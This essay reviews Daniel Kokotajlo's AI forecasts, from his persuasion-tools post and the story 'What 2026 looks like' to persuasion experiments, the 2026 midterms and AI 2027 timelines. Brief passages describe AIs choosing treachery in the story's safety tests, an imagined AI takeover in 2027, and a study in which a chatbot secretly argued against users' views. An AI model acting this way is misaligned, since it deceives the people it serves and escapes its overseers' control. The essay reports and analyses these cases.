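Kokotajlo expects the most important users of these tools to be ideologies, which can use them to recruit outsiders and to keep members from leaving. The balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools, but bigger ones have more money and data, and the tools get better with use, so the big ones should pull further ahead. Central control of the tools would also standardise what members believe and leave less room for breakaway groups. He concludes that there will probably be a rapid transition to fewer and more powerful ideologies, which is in some tension with his opening claim that the tools will improve slowly.

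One reader of the post thought that the number of ideologies might not fall, but that each could become harder for its followers to leave. That alone would make debate harder and destroy sources that all sides trust, as when distrust of public health advice led people to refuse vaccines and masks during the Covid pandemic. Kokotajlo agreed that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number. The change helps his argument, because ideologies could become harder to leave even if the big ones had no advantage in data or money.

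The same reader asked why the subtitle mentioned AI takeover, when the post seemed to describe something that makes catastrophe more likely, or a way for some people to gain power over others. Kokotajlo conceded that this part of the title was "a mistake in retrospect", but still thought some odd cases deserved the name. In his example, some people set a tool, as a joke, to persuade its users to maximise paperclips, try it on themselves and find that it works. They keep using it and set out to conquer everyone else. Humans do all the planning and fighting, but for an inhuman goal that an AI keeps them committed to. He admitted that nobody would do this with paperclips, but he expected some people, perhaps many, to use such tools to become more faithful believers in whatever they already believed, including the mistaken beliefs that everyone has.

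One commenter raised a more fundamental objection, that the problem isn't really about AI. Some values are easier to persuade people of than others, and competition between ideas has always favoured them. New technology changes which values have this advantage, but so does anything else that changes how people argue, including better education. The commenter expected the values that win after such a change to resemble those that won before it. They also thought that skill at persuasion matters only in proportion to people's other skills, so it was unclear whether AI would make things worse.

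Kokotajlo agreed that competition between ideas was the real subject, but he thought persuasion tools still deserved particular attention because they were already arriving and would favour whoever controlled the technology platforms. He also doubted that the new winning ideas would resemble the old ones, since technology might change faster than ideas could adapt. He saw no reason to expect the ideas that spread best to be good or true. Neither of them had evidence about how quickly ideas adapt, so they didn't settle whether AI would differ from earlier changes in this respect.

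### Propaganda in the 2021 story

Nine months later, Kokotajlo put dates on these ideas in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story about the future. In the story's 2024, Russia and other states use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Before the US presidential election, which Kamala Harris wins in the story, campaigns use models trained to change people's opinions. Random polling shows which content pushes people toward a view, and the models learn to make more of it. Chatbots also nudge their users, because the companies that make them reward them partly for convincing people to hold better views.

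By 2026 in the story, propaganda has strengthened surprisingly fast, and regulation is patchy. Building the necessary models is expensive, so small companies use Google's and accept the censorship and propaganda that come with them. Mormons build a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system, but its propaganda is years behind. The internet now has four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay mostly in one and adopt the opinions common there.

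China already had a heavily censored internet in 2021, so the bolder forecast was that Westerners would divide in the same way, and they haven't. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this" on AI propaganda, which had happened much less than he had feared. Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, but plenty of people on the left still use it. Kokotajlo would have claimed success if the division between X and its rival Bluesky had gone further. He noted that even the separate networks that do exist had formed without a push from AI.

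Kokotajlo's usual explanation is that governments, companies and campaigns were slower than he expected to use the technology for bad purposes, but he told Collier he was no longer sure of this. He also suggested a political explanation. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to use moderation to influence debate. He had assumed this would continue, with AI making it more effective, until the right built its own spaces. Instead, the practice became unfashionable, and some companies switched sides. Collier added that developers seem to find it hard to give a model partisan views, because models learn similar attitudes from similar training data.

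Kokotajlo still has "huge error bars" on how much influence AI has had. People who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks the effect could be as large as in the story or close to nothing. He admitted he still reads random comments on Reddit to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows how easily bots could mislead him. This is a fair reason to be uncertain about the propaganda, but it doesn't apply to the forecast of a divided internet, since people would have noticed that.

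### How well chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can change political opinions. Their experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion 8.3 points more than in a control group, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it 10.6 points more. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

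The researchers also built a version of the feedback loop Kokotajlo had described. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind, then had the chatbot send the best of a dozen or more candidate replies. This added 2.3 points for two open models, but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. Other methods he had described were less effective. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, and psychological techniques such as moral reframing worked less well than simply instructing the model to persuade. The models seem to persuade mainly by making many relevant claims, which is very different from the scripted manipulation in Kokotajlo's example.

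The loop raised one model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This counts against the idea that big ideologies will have much better persuasion tools than small groups, although a small group would still need conversations to train on.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across all the experiments, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by about 16 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. This is still bad for collective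 epistemology, because someone who builds a chatbot only to persuade may end up spreading falsehoods without intending to.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching didn't close the gap, but the gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

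### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

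| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a specific policy | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

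The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test so far of the nudging chatbots in Kokotajlo's story, and its result counts against his forecast. But they changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas the companies in the story train their chatbots to persuade. They also tested only chatbots, so the experiment can't show what a newsfeed could do by choosing what people read for years. By the end of 2021, Kokotajlo already suspected that other kinds of persuasion tool were better than chatbots and might always be.

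Opinions also differ on whether anyone would catch a company doing this. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could, because hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Kokotajlo told Collier that a careful company would avoid giving noticeably different answers and instead influence users through the chatbot's general behaviour over many conversations. He doesn't believe companies are doing this. No whistleblower has reported it, and a company would need a way to measure whether each user's views were changing.

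### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 US midterm elections than two years earlier. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political advertisements made or altered with AI, with spending of just under $80 million (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the project's October figures as 220 advertisements and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The 2024 figure fits badly with the story's forecast for that year, but the project looks mainly for AI-made images and video, so it would probably miss a campaign that used AI only to choose its words.

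The advertisements apparently achieved little. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported before the vote that most of them came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Republicans then lost heavily. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) points to James Talarico, one of the candidates shown most often in deepfakes, who won his Senate race in Texas. His victory is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

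Foreign propaganda of the kind Kokotajlo described did occur, but the known cases are small. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. In tests that Ahmed and his colleagues ran at the Brennan Center, chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, so the technology can also work as a defence. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves.

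Chatbots had little opportunity to persuade most voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research showing that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements. In the last week of September, about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation.

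AI can change political opinions in a long conversation, but there is little sign that it has substantially changed what the public believes. Elections are a poor test of Kokotajlo's original claim because a society could become somewhat worse at reasoning and still elect the same people. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon thinks AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. Such a loss is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind in 2020, and a few months of polling or advertising data would not reveal it.

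## What 2026 Looks Like, and how it compares with events

Most of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's August 2021 story, is about AI technology and the business around it, and those parts have matched events much better than the part about propaganda. He wrote it for the Vignettes Workshop, where a vignette means a detailed story of one possible future, told forward from the present.

### Writing one year at a time

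Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote the history of 2023 that then seemed most plausible, and so on. He meant to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or some other end, but he posted the years through 2026 first so that readers' comments could help him with the rest. He claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible.

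Kokotajlo worked this way partly because most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is a bad way to find out where events lead. Serious discussion of AI also relied on abstractions such as "fast takeoff", which two people could use for very different futures. He liked Christiano's stories about how AI might go wrong, but they had no dates or numbers. Writing something definite about every year also made it "painfully obvious" to him how little he knew. At several points he kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. Conversely, he later told Collier, an idea that sounded crazy can turn out to consist of steps that each make sense.

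A story can be very unlikely even if each step is plausible. If it contains 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 35 are true is about 1 in 2,500, but on average 28 will be. The claims in Kokotajlo's story are not independent, since each year builds on the last, but the chance of getting everything right was still tiny. The share of the story that came true is therefore a better measure of its accuracy. Eli Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people a specific hypothesis to consider, even if that hypothesis is improbable.

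### The story from 2022 to 2026

In the story's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. The big companies have models of about the same size that also learn from images and video, and train some of them further as chatbots. Intellectuals find the chatbots shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. Programmers build the first bureaucracies (agent frameworks) and dream of an assistant that could follow instructions like "Buy me a USB stick". The day after posting, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots were already a $2 billion market, forecast to grow about 30% a year. He predicted faster growth.

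By 2023 the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training one takes a year, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses a significant fraction of the chips that Nvidia and its competitors make. Companies earn the money back within a year or so. Investors fund many new products, most of which don't work yet. Almost half of the people concerned with AI risk now expect a point of no return by 2030.

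In the scenario, nobody trains a substantially bigger model in 2024. The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-3 took. The hype fades, new factories relieve the chip shortage, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Some models write notes to themselves as they work, but they get distracted easily and end up producing gibberish.

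In the scenario, companies in 2025 improve their models by running them for longer, in bureaucracies, before they answer. They also train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. One of these systems plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Safety researchers set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and some AIs press a button to "kill all humans". Researchers can also get AIs to explain that Islam is true, so nobody knows what to conclude from the AIs' behaviour in these tests. Training a given model costs a hundredth of what it did in 2020, because better methods and cheaper computing have each reduced the cost tenfold.

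In 2026, the technology behind the Diplomacy player gets AI assistants working. They do many kinds of paid work, and some play video games with their users while chatting about the game. Stock market investors are excited, some workers have lost their jobs, and chips are scarce again. As in 2024, AI has no visible effect on world economic growth.

In the story, hundreds of millions of people now talk regularly to chatbots, and millions of times a day someone asks one about its feelings. Training favours consistent, interesting answers, and "neural nets don't have feelings" is boring. So the chatbots learn to say that some things are painful for them, that the system is rigged and that they want to live in harmony with humans. Kokotajlo called this "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term. Nobody can show whether the chatbots mean what they say.

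### Spicer's grading of the first three years

In February 2025 Jonny Spicer published *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, in which he graded 35 claims from the chapters on 2022 to 2024. He spent about an hour on it, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches. He changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who did not check them all.

| Year | Claims | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
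|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row of Spicer's table lists 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. He also gives an average score of 1.43 (2 is fully right and 0 is wrong), while the table implies 1.34. Despite these errors, the main result holds, and a little over half of the claims were fully right. That share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

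Spicer also rated how hard each claim was to predict. He was most impressed by the claims that revenue would soon cover training costs and that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024, and by the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The claims about 2024 that seemed furthest off were that chatbots would have nearly run out of new users and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Seven chip factories had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips suitable for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Every claim Spicer marked wrong had been speculative when Kokotajlo made it.

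Spicer took his scoring system from a report on the forecasts of famous futurists, in which Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82. Comparing Kokotajlo's score with Asimov's is weak, as Spicer acknowledged, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most a little over three. A second human grader would have been more useful than this comparison. Spicer did have an AI model, o3-mini, grade the claims for 2022 and 2023, and its scores differed from his by 0.75 on average, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 2. But the model couldn't search the web, so the difference is only weak evidence that his grades were unreliable.

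### Kokotajlo's own review

In his 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said that reality had been closer to the story than even he expected. He had foreseen that text-predicting models would become chatbots, that chatbots would then write notes to themselves to reach better answers (now called chain of thought), and that developers would combine them into agents. He thought he had worked out the order by asking what the obvious next step was each time, but had been lucky with the exact years.

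His clearest mistake was about chips. Collier pointed out that companies had delayed nearly all the new factories and that the shortage had worsened, especially for high-bandwidth memory. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build factories and how much AI would help design chips, though he thought his forecasts had too few numbers for anyone to judge how wrong they were.

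He was also wrong about Diplomacy, which an AI called Cicero played well in 2022, three years earlier than in his story. But Cicero matched people only while they didn't know they were playing against a machine. As Kokotajlo remembers it, the developers kept it anonymous because opponents who knew it was a machine might have talked it into giving up its resources. His bigger error was to think that training AI on games would lead to agents. Companies instead trained their agents on problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

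Kokotajlo had also expected assistants to play video games with people, since AI could already play them and developers would only have to add games to the training. He hadn't considered the cost, and told Collier, "I should have done more napkin math." A model has to process many images to follow a game in real time, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

Collier suggested that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo thinks this is a myth and mentioned his forecast that there would be no self-driving cars. That forecast described 2023 reasonably well, but it is less impressive now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

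### The last two chapters in late 2026

Spicer stopped at 2024, so his grades don't cover the story's most important forecast, that assistants would become useful in 2026. This was right, and if anything slightly late for programmers. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, while general assistants that could use a computer still struggled to find users, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The story also correctly forecast that in 2025 models would run for longer before answering and safety researchers would run confusing experiments with treachery. Kokotajlo had also forecast that an AI would write most of a popular LessWrong post that year, but he did not remember any such post.

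In other places he expected too little. The story has hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots. He told Collier that billions already did, and even a more cautious figure is just over a billion. In the story's 2025, AI has almost no useful research ideas, and the one good idea about alignment is probably luck. That was a fair guess for 2025, but nothing in the story's 2026 suggests that this was about to change. In *Hurtling through 2026*, from August, Cotra (2026) described AI proving dozens of theorems. She had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but by August she thought it more or less had.

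The story's cost estimates were also too cautious. Kokotajlo started from Cotra's forecast and assumed somewhat faster progress, with better methods giving a tenfold gain over five years. If methods improve by 200% a year, the rate in Crox's report card, the five-year gain is more than 200-fold. The abilities in the story still arrived roughly on time, so they may have needed more effective compute than he assumed.

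Among technical subjects, AI at the end of 2026 was behind the story mainly in games. Kokotajlo had imagined companions that could play several games online and talk intelligently about them. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the 1996 game *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps. As in the story, there was a chip shortage in 2026, but it was the earlier shortage, which had never ended.

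The forecast about chatbots' views of themselves is harder to judge. Companies at first had chatbots deny having feelings, and Kokotajlo was right that this wouldn't last. Anthropic now gives Claude a carefully described character and avoids training it to deny feelings, while OpenAI presents ChatGPT more as a tool. Kokotajlo had expected competition for users to cause the change, but Collier thought that Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, had acted out of conviction, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on the market. The nearest thing to the story's class consciousness was "spiralism", a mystical way of talking that spread among some chatbots and their users in the summer of 2025. People posted these conversations online, where they became training data for later models, a loop that Kokotajlo says he did not predict.

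### How much credit the story deserves

Many of the claims are too vague to grade with confidence. One of the 35 was that "the hype is building" in 2022. Spicer counted the forecast of no substantially bigger models in 2024 among the best in the story, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones. Both readings are possible because nobody defined "substantially".

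The graders were also mostly friendly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, such as American limits on chip exports, which came in 2022 rather than 2024. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, as did Lifland, whose comments led Spicer to change some grades. Nardo (2026), a less sympathetic reader, agrees in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts held up but finds that the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Spicer had a similar impression. Nardo thinks this matters more now because politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and forecasters can't predict them by extending a line on a graph.

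Kokotajlo anticipated some of this criticism. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021. That is a fair reply to someone who only lists his mistakes. But without a rival story, nobody can tell how much of his success came from unusual skill and how much another informed person would have matched.

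Other insiders might also have made quite good predictions. Kokotajlo remembers acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that the story seemed about right. He believes the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things while nobody else does, then extrapolate fairly simply. On this view, he deserves credit mainly for taking language models seriously in 2021, and his advantage should shrink now that everybody watches them.

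His claims also tended to succeed or fail together. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. During such a period, anyone who tended to expect fast progress would have scored well on many questions at once. The story is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were going, but it amounts to far fewer than 35 separate tests of his judgement.

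### The unfinished sequel and *AI 2027*

The published story ends with the world still recognisable. Kokotajlo said in a comment under *What 2026 looks like*, after ChatGPT's release, that AI takes over in 2027 in his draft of the next chapter. His median forecast for AGI was about 2029 when he wrote the story, but the story's events made takeover seem imminent. He found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, so he posted the earlier years and never finished the rest.

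He mentioned it because he suspected many readers who expected powerful AI to be more than twenty years away had thought the story was roughly right without noticing what it implied. He asked them to name any ability AI would need for takeover, or for speeding up its own development, that the story did not already include in at least a weak form. Much of the discussion that followed was about whether machines could take the planet Mercury apart for solar collectors without melting, which has little to do with his question. The story's good record can't settle the question either, because that record covers only the years before the most extreme events.

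Kokotajlo and four co-authors returned to those events in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They again wrote one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started over. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. A critic on Second Thoughts objected that the figure depended largely on benchmark scores and data centres, and that AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue, which he considers an important measure, had since passed the scenario's forecast.

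His timelines then became much shorter. METR, a group that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo's own version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He and his colleagues now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to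 3 times the historical one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of an AI able to replace those researchers arriving in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo thought that companies were slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, but said it could take until 2028 or 2029.
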